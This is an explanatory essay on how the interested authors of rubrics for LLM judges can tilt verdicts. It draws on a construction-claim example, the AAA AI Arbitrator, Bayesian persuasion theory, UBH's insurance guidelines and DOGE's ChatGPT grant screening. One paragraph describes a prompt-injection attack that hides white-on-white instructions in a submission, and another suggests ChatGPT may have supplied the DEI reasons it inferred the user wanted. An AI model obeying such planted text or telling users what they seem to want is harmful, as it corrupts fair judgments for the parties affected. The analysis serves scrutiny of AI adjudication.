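# Interested parties writing the rubric an AI adjudicator follows

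## What is an AI adjudicator's rubric, and who writes it?

An AI adjudicator is an AI system whose verdict settles, or largely settles, a dispute, a claim, a grade or a comparison. It is usually an LLM judge, which is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) instructed to score items or choose between them. Its rubric is everything people have written down for it to follow. The term comes from education, where teachers use rubrics to grade essays consistently. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define the language-model version as "a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs". An interested author is a person or organisation that writes or edits the rubric and gains or loses by the verdicts.

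### A rubric for one construction claim

Take an invented but ordinary dispute. An electrical subcontractor on an office building wants an extra $18,000 for moving conduit after the ceiling plan changed. The general contractor, who hired the subcontractor, refuses to pay. Their contract sends disputes of this size to an LLM judge, with these instructions:

> Decide whether the general contractor owes payment for the extra work. Mark each criterion "met", "not met" or "cannot assess".
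>
> 1. The work fell outside the original scope. (Weight 3)
> 2. The general contractor ordered the work. "Ordered" means that the project manager signed a written change order. (Weight 3)
> 3. The subcontractor gave notice of the extra cost within seven days of starting. (Weight 2)
> 4. Time sheets support the amount claimed. (Weight 2)
>
> Add the weights of the criteria met and divide by the total weight. Award payment if the result is 0.6 or more. Count any criterion marked "cannot assess" as not met. Rely only on the subcontract, signed change orders, the general contractor's daily site log and the time sheets.

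The work was plainly outside the original scope, and the time sheets support the amount. The site log records that the superintendent, who runs the site day to day, told the electricians to move the conduit, but nobody signed a change order. The subcontractor emailed notice on the third day, but emails aren't on the list of permitted sources, and the log doesn't mention notice. So the judge marks the first and fourth criteria as met, the second as not met and the third as impossible to assess. That gives 5 points out of 10, a score of 0.5, and the subcontractor gets nothing.

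The rubric has six working parts. The criteria are the questions the judge must answer, and the definitions fix what the words in them mean. Weights set how much each answer counts. The threshold is the score, or the strength of evidence, that a case must reach for a given verdict. The default rule settles what happens when evidence is missing or unclear, and the named sources are the documents, websites or datasets on which the judge is to rely. In this case a single change to any of the six reverses the result:

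| Part changed | The change | New score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Rubric as written | 0.50 | No payment |
| Criteria | Drop the notice requirement | 5/8 = 0.63 | Payment |
| Definitions | "Ordered" includes a spoken instruction from the superintendent | 8/10 = 0.80 | Payment |
| Weights | The order counts 1 instead of 3 | 5/8 = 0.63 | Payment |
| Threshold | 0.5 instead of 0.6 | 5/10 = 0.50 | Payment |
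| Default rule | Leave out any criterion the judge cannot assess | 5/8 = 0.63 | Payment |
| Named sources | Add project emails | 7/10 = 0.70 | Payment |

The example is deliberately a close case. The subcontractor would win under every row of the table if there were a signed change order, and would lose under every row if the work were inside the original scope and there were no time sheets. The rubric's drafting matters in the cases between these, where something is missing or arguable, and those are presumably the cases people bother to dispute.

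The arithmetic is realistic. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source toolkit for building such rubrics. For yes-or-no criteria with positive weights, the toolkit computes the same fraction. It also allows negative weights as penalties. The judge can answer that it cannot assess a criterion, and whoever sets up the rubric chooses how the software handles that answer, such as by dropping the criterion from the calculation, scoring it as zero, or giving partial credit. This default rule is a configuration setting that few people affected by the verdict would think to ask about.

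The rubric's author often also controls two choices outside its text. One is which model acts as judge. Rao and Callison-Burch had two LLM judges grade research reports from three AI systems on the same 931 criteria. OpenAI's system averaged 0.62 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge and 0.77 with Gemini 3 Flash. The judges agreed on 78.5% of individual criteria. Both ranked Google's system first, but its lead over OpenAI's was statistically significant under only one of them. The test's original evaluation, which used an older Claude model as judge, put OpenAI's system very slightly ahead. An author who set the pass mark at 0.7 could pass or fail the same work by choosing the judge.

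The other choice is how much of the file the model receives. If the general contractor's software forwards the site log but not the emails, it restricts the model's sources just as a written rule would, without the restriction being written down.

### Where LLM judges work, and who instructs them

Most LLM judging happens outside courts and contracts. AI developers use LLM judges to train other models. Commonly, a model produces two answers, a judge picks the better one according to written principles, and the picks (called preference labels) become the training signal. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which Chen and colleagues count among the early moves towards explicit criteria, worked this way in 2022. The developer normally writes the principles and also sells the finished model, so it could gain from a rubric that favours answers that, for example, keep customers subscribed or criticise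 the company less.

Grading benchmarks is the other large use. The 931 criteria above belong to ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research. Experienced AI researchers wrote its rubrics and weighted each criterion from 1 (nice to have) to 3 (a core finding). Academics who write such a rubric may have little stake in which company ranks first, but a company that publishes a benchmark and enters its own model has a large stake, because buyers and investors read the rankings. A few weights could decide a close ranking.

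Public bodies can use LLM judges to sort grants and contracts, as US officials did with humanities grants in 2025. The officials who write the criteria may want a certain outcome, such as a smaller budget or a particular supplier. On prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, the platform or the person proposing the market writes the settlement terms. The platform earns fees, and the proposer may have a bet on the outcome.

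In arbitration, a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to accept an arbitrator's decision, the rubric's author varies. A company can put instructions for the AI judge in its standard contract, as the general contractor might have done with the conduit rubric. An arbitrator can also make up the instructions. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, a plaintiff accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide a dispute in 2024. If that happened, the rubric was whatever the arbitrator typed. A federal court in California dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), so it didn't rule on the accusation. Or the institution running the arbitration can write the instructions for everybody.

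### The AAA's AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit, took that third route. In November 2025 it opened its AI Arbitrator to two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide on documents alone. Both sides must agree to use it, according to the launch notice, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The conduit claim would fit, and filing it would cost the subcontractor $2,500.

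Neither party writes any of the instructions. An earlier announcement, *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025), describes a "structured legal prompt library" and training on more than 1,500 past construction awards and expert-labelled examples. The AAA developed the system with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey, and took feedback from construction attorneys and arbitrators on its panel. *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, an AAA interview with its technology chief Diana Didia, adds that the association confines the models to defined collections of documents. In the terms used above, the prompts presumably contain the criteria and definitions, and the document collections are the named sources. Under the association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the AAA or the human arbitrator may "direct the AI as needed", but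 only the AAA may interpret the rules.

The parties can check the AI's understanding of their case. After they file their arguments and evidence, the system summarises the claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and each side can correct the summary. The system then produces a timeline and an account of the positions and main issues, on which the parties can comment. According to the AAA's product page, *AI Arbitrator*, they do not see the system's analysis of the key issues or its draft award. So the subcontractor could point out that the summary had missed the superintendent's instruction, but could not find out before the award arrived that the analysis gave no weight to a spoken instruction.

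The human arbitrator sees the analysis, can give the AI feedback on it, and may approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft before signing. The AI selects the arbitrator from the AAA's roster, but the AAA will replace an arbitrator if a party objects on grounds such as bias. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

It is hard to tell from the AAA's own descriptions how much the human arbitrator decides. According to its product page, the tool makes no case decisions, but under the rules the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI, and in the Didia interview the system proposes outcomes that arbitrators must validate. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, raises the concern that arbitrators will become reviewers of machine output, because people tend to accept a machine's recommendation even when it contains errors. One way to find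 out would be to count how often arbitrators change the result in the draft. If they sign most drafts unchanged, the tool is effectively an AI adjudicator. But as of March 2026 the tool had yet to produce its first award, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The law firm attributed this partly to the need for both parties' consent.

Outsiders can read a fair amount about the system but little of the instructions it follows. Law360's *The AI Arbitrator* (2025), by two construction lawyers, lists what the AAA has published: answers to common questions, governance principles, and material on the tool's scope, training data, ethics and privacy. The list does not include the prompt library. A party can ask for copies of case documents afterwards, but the AAA decides which of them are confidential, and under the rules the parties agree not to call the arbitrator or AAA staff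 to testify. Courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning, the law professor David Horton told Bloomberg. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) released a Resolution Simulator, which applies the same reasoning to one side's submissions and returns a non-binding decision. A party could learn something about the instructions by varying the facts it submits and seeing how the decision changes.

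Secrecy of this sort would be alarming if the general contractor had written the prompts, but the AAA has less stake in who wins. It collects the same filing fee either way, and because either side can refuse the AI Arbitrator, it would lose subcontractors' consent if it became known for favouring contractors. It still has a weak interest in the verdicts because it depends on companies naming it in their contracts. Even an institution with no stake could write a lopsided rubric by accident. Before launch the AAA tested the system against completed cases, and *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026), a set of slides by Didia, gives "human parity" as the benchmark, so past awards set the standard. Gorer points out that such awards are often confidential and that the institution may have selected them, so any bias in them could carry over unintentionally into new drafts.

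### Two neighbouring problems

Who writes the rubric is a separate question from how biased the judging model is, though people often confuse the two. Many LLM judges are sensitive to the order in which options appear, which is why Rao and Callison-Burch shuffle the options by default. When they tested Gemini 3 Flash on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with known labels, its scores were 0.17 too high on average on a scale from 0 to 1, and it caught only 14% of the replies that were too long. Such errors can occur even when nobody has a reason to slant the rubric. In the conduit case, by contrast, the judge read the log correctly, applied the definition as written and added correctly, so a better model would have reached the same 0.5. The two problems can still combine, since an author who knows that a judge is lenient or favors the first option can write the rubric with that in mind.

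A rubric written by an interested party can also be confused with hidden instructions, which security researchers call prompt injection. A party hides text in its own submission, perhaps in white letters on a white page, to instruct the judge to find in that party's favour. The subcontractor could try this in a time sheet. She has no authority to instruct the judge, so a judge that ignores the hidden text is working properly. Engineers can try to train models to resist such text, or try to filter it out. Neither remedy applies to the general contractor's definition of "ordered", because it appears where instructions belong, in a contract both parties signed, and a judge that disregarded it would be malfunctioning.

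## Why can an impartial judge still give the author the result it wants?

A judge with no stake in a case can go only on the evidence she receives, and somebody else often decides which evidence to collect. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) is the standard analysis of that power. "Bayesian" refers to Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. The paper shows that a person can often gain a lot just by choosing what a decision-maker will learn, even if she reasons perfectly and knows what he is doing.

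The theory has two players. The sender chooses a test, and the receiver sees the result and acts on it. Both start from the same prior, the probability they give to the disputed fact before any evidence. The test fixes how likely each result is if the fact is true and if it is false. Economists call the test a signal, meaning the whole procedure and not a single message. The sender also has commitment, which means that he chooses the test in advance, the receiver knows which one he chose, and the sender cannot alter or hide the result.

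### The prosecutor's investigation

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the sender is a prosecutor and the receiver is a judge. The judge minds convicting an innocent person as much as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and the theory assumes she convicts.) The prosecutor wants convictions regardless of guilt. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witness, and he must by law report whatever he finds.

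If he investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone, because 0.3 is below 0.5. If he investigates perfectly, she convicts the guilty 30%. His best choice lies in between: an investigation that flags every guilty defendant and also flags each innocent one with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, that gives:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Innocent | 30 | 40 | 70 |
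| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

By Bayes's rule, the probability that a flagged defendant is guilty is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5. That is just enough to convict, so the judge convicts all 60 flagged defendants. She does so even though she knows that 70 of the 100 defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximise convictions, because she has no better option for any flagged defendant.

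Bayes's rule requires only that the judge's beliefs after the investigation average out to the prior, as they do here: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Within that limit, the prosecutor can choose any distribution of beliefs. His investigation flags every guilty defendant, along with enough innocent ones that a flagged defendant is guilty with probability 0.5, the minimum the judge needs to convict. If that probability were 0.6, he could flag more innocent defendants and the judge would still convict everyone flagged.

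The judge neither gains nor loses from the investigation. Her verdicts are right in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without investigating. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms people in practice, those people are probably not fully rational.

The result depends on the judge having to choose between two verdicts. If she could set a sentence in proportion to the probability of guilt, the average sentence would be the same under every possible investigation, and the prosecutor would gain nothing by designing one. He also gains nothing if the prior probability of guilt is already 0.5 or higher, because the judge would convict by default and he would prefer no investigation.

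### From the investigation to the rubric

An interested author is the sender, and whoever acts on the verdict is the receiver. The test consists of the rubric, the LLM that applies it, and the file the LLM reads. The LLM judge therefore corresponds to the forensic laboratory in the courtroom example rather than to the judge.

The same numbers fit the conduit dispute. Suppose the general contractor receives 100 claims for extra work, of which 30 are unfounded and 70 are sound. An LLM drafts the verdicts, and a human arbitrator, who sees only "pay" or "don't pay", signs a rejection if the claim is at least as likely to be unfounded as sound. The contractor's rubric requires a signed change order. None of the unfounded claims has one, but neither do 30 of the sound ones, because the superintendent gave those orders aloud. The LLM therefore rejects 60 claims, whereas an accurate rubric would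 have led to 30 rejections. The arbitrator can know all of this and still sign every rejection, because half of the rejected claims are unfounded.

The theory describes the prosecutor's 3/7 as a matter of chance, but nothing in this rubric looks like a lottery. Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, explains with school grades how this is possible. A grading policy can be random with respect to ability simply because it counts something unrelated to ability, such as attendance. The paperwork in this rubric has the same role as attendance in that example.

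The author also benefits from how little the arbitrator sees. If the draft showed which claims had failed only because they lacked a signature, she could probably rescue many of the sound ones. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender never needs to give the receiver anything richer than a recommended action, so a bare verdict serves the author as well as any report could. Coarse grades work similarly. Kamenica notes that a school may improve its students' job prospects by issuing only a few broad grades, since employers then can't tell apart students with the same grade.

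A written rubric also gives its author the commitment that the theory requires. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) point out in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* that a prosecutor who mainly wants convictions and cannot commit to a procedure cannot credibly tell a judge anything useful. A contractor that simply announced which claims were unfounded would have the same problem. If it instead publishes a rubric and a machine applies that rubric to every claim, the rejections carry some information, and the arbitrator has a reason to sign them.

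### Where the comparison is loose

The courtroom judge allows for the prosecutor's motives when she interprets a flag, but an LLM judge doesn't allow for the author's motives when it applies a rubric, largely because developers train LLMs to follow instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) directs its models to obey users and developers except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safer answer. A slanted definition of "ordered" is unlikely to fall into one of those categories.

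LLMs can take motives into account in other settings. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave LLMs product recommendations from people whose incentives were stated, and compared the LLMs' conclusions with those of an ideal reasoner. For models that answer without extended reasoning, the correlation was above 0.78. It fell below 0.2 when the LLMs judged products from 300 sponsored segments in YouTube videos, though prompting them to think about the speaker's intentions and incentives helped substantially. However, a listener is free to doubt a recommendation, while an LLM adjudicator is instructed to apply the rubric even if it suspects the rubric's author.

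So any discounting is up to the receiver, and sometimes there is no receiver. If the contractor's payment software carries out the LLM's verdicts automatically, nobody has to be persuaded that a rejected claim is probably unfounded. The contractor could then write a rubric that rejects 90 claims out of 100. The 60% in the example is the limit a rational reader imposes, and Kamenica and Gentzkow show that senders with less power to commit can't exceed it. The limit doesn't apply when nobody reviews the verdicts or when readers assume the rubric is accurate. To discount the verdicts, the arbitrator would also need to know how many sound claims lack a signed order, and she may not know that.

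The theory gives the losing party no role. In the courtroom example, the defendant makes no decisions, and his losses count only because the judge cares about justice. The subcontractor is in much the same position once she has signed the contract, since she usually cannot reject a verdict she dislikes.

### Faked evidence and secret tests

So far only the author has behaved strategically. The people being judged may do so too, which makes a steered rubric harder to recognise. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) studies a test whose designer is on the receiver's side, but whose subject can secretly falsify what goes into it. Its main example is a carmaker that programs its vehicles to emit less during emissions tests. Falsifying costs more the further the faked figure is from the true one.

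The best test sets a pass mark stricter than the standard the designer cares about. Makers of compliant cars that fall short of the mark then exaggerate their results enough to pass, while makers of non-compliant cars would have to exaggerate too much for it to be worthwhile. When faking is easier, the designer must also give some non-compliant cars a chance of passing without it, so that their makers have less reason to cheat. If makers can fake results freely and without detection, the receiver can't learn anything useful from any test.

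A neutral author might require a signed change order out of worry that subcontractors will invent spoken instructions, so a strict rule alone doesn't show that a rubric was written to favor one side. To judge that, one would have to know how often claimants invent such instructions and how many honest claims the rule defeats.

Authors can also cheat by running extra tests and publishing only the flattering results. A company might announce a benchmark in advance, report the score faithfully, and then try its product on several others in private. Dai and colleagues find that being able to run these private tests can hurt the company. Suppose a buyer will place no order, a small order or a large one, depending on how likely the product is to be good. After a middling result on the announced benchmark, the buyer would place a small order. The company is tempted to run a decisive test in secret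 and reveal the result only if it is good. A buyer who understands this will take the lack of a second result as a sign that a secret test went badly, and may not place even the small order.

If the buyer is uncertain enough about how many private tests the company can run, the company ends up worse off than if it could have promised to run none. The problem disappears when the buyer knows the exact number, because the company can run that many pointless tests and publish them all, which proves that it has hidden nothing. The courtroom prosecutor doesn't face the problem either. A flagged defendant is already convicted, so the prosecutor has nothing to gain from another test. An author may therefore lose less from suspicion of hidden tests if its rubric produces a yes or no than if it produces a score on a scale.

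### What limits the author

The prosecutor's 60% conviction rate depends on the judge having no other source of evidence. The table shows how his best rate falls when she has one, with the prior and her standard of proof unchanged.

| What the judge can do | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Only read the prosecutor's result | 60% | 70% |
| Use an independent test instead, which is right 90% of the time | 40% | 90% |
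| Order a perfect second test, at a tenth of the value of a correct verdict | 33% | 97% |
| Also see the results of a defence lawyer who can run any test | 30% | 100% |
| Bind herself to acquit unless guilt is certain | 30% | 100% |

The right to refuse the prosecutor's investigation helps the judge only if she has something better to use instead. Simply ignoring it gains her nothing, because she would be right 70% of the time with or without it. If she can switch to an independent test that is right in 90 cases out of 100, the prosecutor has to match that accuracy, and he can then get only 10 innocent defendants convicted. Parties offered the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator have this kind of alternative, since either side can withhold consent and go to an ordinary arbitrator. A subcontractor offered a standard contract can at most refuse the whole job, and whether enough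 subcontractors do so to restrain the drafter is an empirical question.

The option of a second test constrains the prosecutor even if the judge never uses it. The judge in the third row would order the test whenever the probability of guilt was between 0.1 and 0.9. The prosecutor does best to avoid this by making his flag 90% reliable, and the judge then convicts a third of defendants without ordering the second test. Research that Kamenica reviews finds more generally that the analysis can assume the receiver never gathers the extra information, and that her ability to gather it never helps the sender.

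However, *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* (2022) cites two papers in which a receiver's ability to learn more can leave both her and the sender worse off. The sender designs his test around the check he expects, and the new test may suit her less well than the old one. For rubrics, the practical obstacle is more likely to be getting a second rubric written by somebody with no stake in the result. Once it exists, running the same file through an LLM again costs little.

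Rival authors help most when their interests are opposed. If the prosecutor and the defence can each add any test they like, and the judge sees every result, the judge learns the truth. The defence would add tests to separate the innocent from the guilty among defendants who would otherwise be convicted, and the prosecutor would do the same among those who would otherwise be acquitted. This requires that each side can add information freely, but a contract normally names one rubric and the subcontractor can't submit her own. It also requires a real conflict of interest. Adding a second prosecutor need not change anything, since both would be content with 60%. Companies that publish competing benchmarks are opposed over which product ranks first, but they may all be happy for buyers to overrate such products in general.

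The last row is the most demanding. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that a receiver could force the sender to reveal everything by committing to the sender's worst outcome whenever any doubt remains. The judge would then have to acquit even a defendant who was 95% likely to be guilty, when she would rather convict. A law or a standing rule could hold her to that commitment, but guilty defendants would go free whenever certainty is out of reach.

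## How do wording and thresholds tilt a rubric that reads as neutral?

A rubric writer can often change one number and get an effect similar to what the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example achieved by designing a whole investigation.

### Moving a pass mark

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims, half of them valid. An LLM judge scores each claim, and the insurer pays every claim that reaches the pass mark. Valid claims score 70 on average and invalid ones 50. In both groups the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, so about two-thirds lie within 15 points of their group's average.

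| Pass mark | Valid claims denied | Invalid claims paid | All claims paid | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 46 | 250 | 704 | 70% |
| 60 | 126 | 126 | 500 | 75% |
| 62 | 148 | 106 | 458 | 75% |
| 70 | 250 | 46 | 296 | 70% |

Moving the mark from 60 to 70 lowers accuracy only from about 75% to 70%, but it roughly doubles wrongful denials, cuts wrongful payments by almost two-thirds, and reduces the number of claims the insurer pays by 41%. A mark of 50 is exactly as accurate as a mark of 70, but the insurer would pay more than twice as many claims under it. So somebody who checked only the share of correct verdicts couldn't tell a rubric that favours claimants from one that favours the insurer.

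A smaller change adds even fewer errors. Raising the mark from 60 to 62 adds only two per 1,000 claims and spares the insurer 42 payments. At a score of 60, valid and invalid claims are equally common, so just above it nearly every extra wrongful denial is offset by one fewer wrongful payment. An author who wanted to avoid attention could still gain quite a lot from a two-point increase.

An insurer could choose a mark of 70 in good faith. Accuracy counts wrongful payments and wrongful denials as equally bad, but an insurer could reasonably think wrongful payments are worse, for example because they raise everybody's premiums. In this example, a claim that scores exactly 70 is 2.4 times as likely to be valid as invalid, so 70 is the best mark for someone who thinks a wrongful payment is 2.4 times as bad as a wrongful denial. An author who wrote that ratio into the rubric would have to defend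 it, but probably nobody would ask them to justify "pass mark: 70".

Words can set a threshold too. In a lawsuit over mental-health coverage, one guideline demanded "clear and compelling evidence" that a patient needed more treatment to avoid getting acutely worse. A psychiatrist testifying for the insurer said this meant "reasonably likely". When the judge pressed him, he conceded that the literal words were stricter and set an "impossible metric".

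### An insurer's guidelines

The guideline belonged to United Behavioral Health (UBH), a UnitedHealth company that manages mental-health and addiction benefits for health plans. In *Wit v. United Behavioral Health*, members of those plans sued over treatment UBH had refused to cover between 2011 and 2017. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the evidence from the ten-day trial in its *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2019).

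Doctors and psychologists working for UBH, not an AI, decided whether each request met the written criteria, much as an LLM judge would. The company audited whether different reviewers reached the same answer, and the results met or beat its 90% target from 2011 to 2016. Some of its witnesses testified that reviewers could depart from the guidelines when their clinical judgement differed. The district court didn't believe them and found that staff applied the guidelines as written. Any slant in the decisions would therefore have come mainly from the guidelines themselves.

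Every plan in the case covered treatment only if it followed generally accepted standards of care. UBH said that its guidelines expressed those standards, and the general principles at the front more or less did. They included supporting a patient's "broader recovery goals". A section on best practice told clinicians to collect the history of the illness, the patient's medical and educational history, and much else. But coverage depended on a separate list of criteria, which often left no way for that information to count. Someone who read only the opening pages could easily have concluded that the guidelines met the standards.

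The criteria focused on acute symptoms, which are severe, recent and usually short-lived. Sometimes adding one word was enough to create that focus. In July 2010 a UBH committee was revising a guideline that required a reasonable expectation of improvement in the patient's condition, and it decided to "clarify" that this meant the patient's *acute* condition. A person with long-standing depression whose latest crisis had passed might well have met the old requirement, because treatment could still improve the underlying illness, but would have had trouble meeting the new one.

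In 2014 UBH added "why now" factors to its guidelines. Its chief medical officer took the phrase from writing on crisis intervention. The guidelines defined these factors as acute changes in the patient's symptoms or circumstances that led to admission. To qualify for a level of care, such as a residential programme, a patient had to need it because of those changes. Someone who needed residential treatment for a chronic illness that hadn't recently changed would not qualify, even if she met every other criterion.

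UBH's witnesses said that "why now" encouraged reviewers to consider the whole person. The district court noted that the guidelines listed medical history and similar matters separately from the "why now" factors, which would make little sense if the phrase already included them. UBH removed the phrase in 2017, after the court let the case proceed as a class action, but the new version still required that treatment of "the factors leading to admission" call for the level of care requested.

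Another narrowing came from the wording of two neighbouring criteria in the guidelines used from 2015 to 2017. Many psychiatric patients have more than one condition, and accepted practice is to treat those conditions together. One criterion required the proposed level of care to allow clinicians to treat the patient's current condition "safely, efficiently, and effectively", while the other required only that any conditions she had at the same time be "safely managed". If a patient with severe depression asked for residential treatment for alcohol addiction, the criteria pointed towards an outpatient programme as long as it could treat the drinking and keep the depression from becoming dangerous, even if it did nothing to make the depression better.

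### How finance staff shaped the text

UBH had a direct interest in these words. In the class, 27,734 members had fully insured plans, so UBH bore the risk that their treatment would cost more than it had projected when setting premiums. Another 39,257 belonged to plans that paid for treatment themselves and paid UBH a fee to administer the benefits. UBH's incentive was weaker there, but those customers cared about costs, and UBH used the same guidelines for everyone.

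Staff from the company's finance and "affordability" departments sat on the committee that approved the guidelines. Doctors on the committee received monthly briefings on spending against targets. One senior doctor testified that the committee rarely discussed money and that the finance department's representative rarely attended or spoke. The district court thought this testimony proved little, because the members already knew what their decisions would cost.

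Particular decisions are stronger evidence than who sat on the committee. In late 2016 the committee approved wider coverage of a behavioural therapy for autism, and the chief executive overruled it, telling staff to be "more mindful of the business implications". When outside reviewers began to overturn UBH's refusals to cover magnetic stimulation for depression, the company had its finance department estimate the cost. A committee then recommended covering the treatment only in plans where UBH wouldn't be paying for it. The company's own lawyer advised that UBH couldn't make that distinction.

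UBH could also have used an independent rubric, the American Society of Addiction Medicine (ASAM) criteria for matching patients to levels of care. It considered adopting them in 2012, 2013, 2014 and 2016, and its addiction specialists recommended doing so each time. One of the doctors involved testified that he never heard a clinical objection. The finance department withheld its approval because it couldn't estimate what the change would cost, and UBH kept its own guidelines. One medical director had warned that the ASAM criteria would usually lead to more approvals.

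UBH defended its guidelines by pointing out that it revised them every year, consulted outside clinicians, and held accreditation from the two leading bodies in the field. But those bodies assess how a company develops its guidelines, not what the guidelines require. UBH paid outside clinicians $150 for written comments and asked whether the guidelines were easy to use, or whether it should add or delete any criteria, but it didn't specifically ask whether they matched accepted standards of care. Connecticut's regulator relied on UBH's own comparison of its guidelines with the ASAM criteria. UBH told the regulator that its guidelines included three levels of residential care from those criteria, and the district court found that UBH knew this was false.

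### What survived on appeal

UBH had a better argument about its contracts, which was that a plan can refuse to cover substandard treatment without promising to cover all treatment that meets the standard. The plans also gave UBH discretion to interpret their terms. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, reversed the judgment in 2022, then reconsidered and in August 2023 reversed only part of it. The court accepted the argument about the contracts but left open whether UBH had breached its duties in writing the guidelines.

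The trial court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, ruled on that question again on 5 August 2025 and turned its conclusions into an *Amended Remedies Order*, dated 3 February 2026. In the order, the court accepts that the plans didn't oblige UBH to cover everything that met accepted standards, but declares that UBH breached its duties of loyalty and care as a fiduciary, someone legally required to act in other people's interests. It calls the misconduct "willful and systematic" and the guidelines "significantly and pervasively more restrictive" than accepted standards.

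The order permanently bars UBH from using the old guidelines to decide whether treatment meets accepted standards, but it may reuse limited passages that describe those standards accurately. For five years, any criteria UBH adopts for that purpose must reflect the standards the court found and any applicable state law. A 2020 order had required UBH to reconsider tens of thousands of denied claims. The district court vacated that order in light of the appeal, and the new one requires no reconsideration.

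The plan members therefore won a ruling about the text and how UBH wrote it. They had agreed early on not to ask the court whether any particular patient should have received benefits, so the case produced no estimate of how many denials the wording caused. Some patients would presumably have been denied benefits under the ASAM criteria too, or under another exclusion in their plans.

### A one-line rubric for humanities grants

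Even a short rubric can have this effect. In March 2025 two staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which the Trump administration had set up to cut spending, arrived at the National Endowment for the Humanities. The endowment's staff had already rated its recent grants for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology", all of which the president had ordered agencies to stop funding. One of the DOGE staff, Justin Fox, took the grants marked "not applicable" and entered their descriptions into ChatGPT.

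His prompt asked: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" It told the model to answer factually in fewer than 120 characters, starting with yes or no. McMahon's *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), by the federal judge who heard the resulting lawsuits, describes how this worked. Fox didn't define DEI for ChatGPT, and he admitted that he was unsure how it understood the term. It saw only the short description of each project in a spreadsheet. (Another DOGE tool, for Veterans Affairs contracts, also worked from incomplete text.)

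Like a longer rubric, the prompt has a criterion and a threshold. The criterion is a relation to DEI, which the prompt doesn't define, and "at all" sets the threshold about as low as it can go. The prompt gave the model no option to answer "can't tell", and the 120-character limit left little room to explain that a connection was slight. The spreadsheet recorded a slight connection as a plain "yes".

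Some of the answers were arguable. A documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust does concern a persecuted group, whether or not that justifies cancelling its grant. Others were hard to explain under any definition. ChatGPT flagged a scholarly edition of surviving Roman laws because it "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". It also flagged the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, a museum of ornamental metalwork, and a project to digitise old recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra.

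McMahon also suggested that after so many similar requests, ChatGPT might have inferred that the user wanted reasons to call grants DEI, and supplied them. That is plausible, but the record doesn't show whether it happened. Someone could test it by giving ChatGPT the same grant descriptions with a neutral question and a written definition of DEI, then counting how many answers changed.

Michael McDonald, the acting head of the endowment, didn't know that Fox had used ChatGPT, but he could see that some of the stated reasons made no sense. On 1 April he emailed Fox that DOGE should spare any grant whose rationale showed no DEI component, but added that the decision was DOGE's. Fox and his colleague rejected the recommendation and sent the termination notices under McDonald's name. In the terms of the persuasion model, McDonald was the person best placed to discount the verdicts, but he had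 no power to act on his doubts.

Press accounts of the case give different totals. According to McMahon, DOGE listed about 1,477 grants for cancellation and spared only about 40 from the Biden years. It ended 1,057 because it classified them as related to DEI. The final lists combined ChatGPT's answers with the endowment staff's ratings, so the prompt alone doesn't account for that figure. DOGE might have cancelled many of the grants whatever ChatGPT answered, since it also cancelled grants that didn't fit the new administration's priorities, and McDonald testified that the aim was to start again with a clean slate. For some grants, the prompt may have served more to justify the cancellation than to decide it.

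### The government's defence

Fox described ChatGPT's answers as an "intermediary step". The government's lawyers argued that if anyone had sorted grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT and not the officials. Anyone who writes a rubric for an AI adjudicator could use the same argument to avoid responsibility for the verdicts, because the AI always applies the rubric.

McMahon rejected it because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and then adopted the results. The government couldn't point to a single grant for which Fox had read ChatGPT's rationale, disagreed with it and kept the funding. This weakened the claim that ChatGPT's output was only an intermediate step. Fox had also testified that he agreed with the classification of the documentary about slave labour, which made it harder to present the answers as the model's own.

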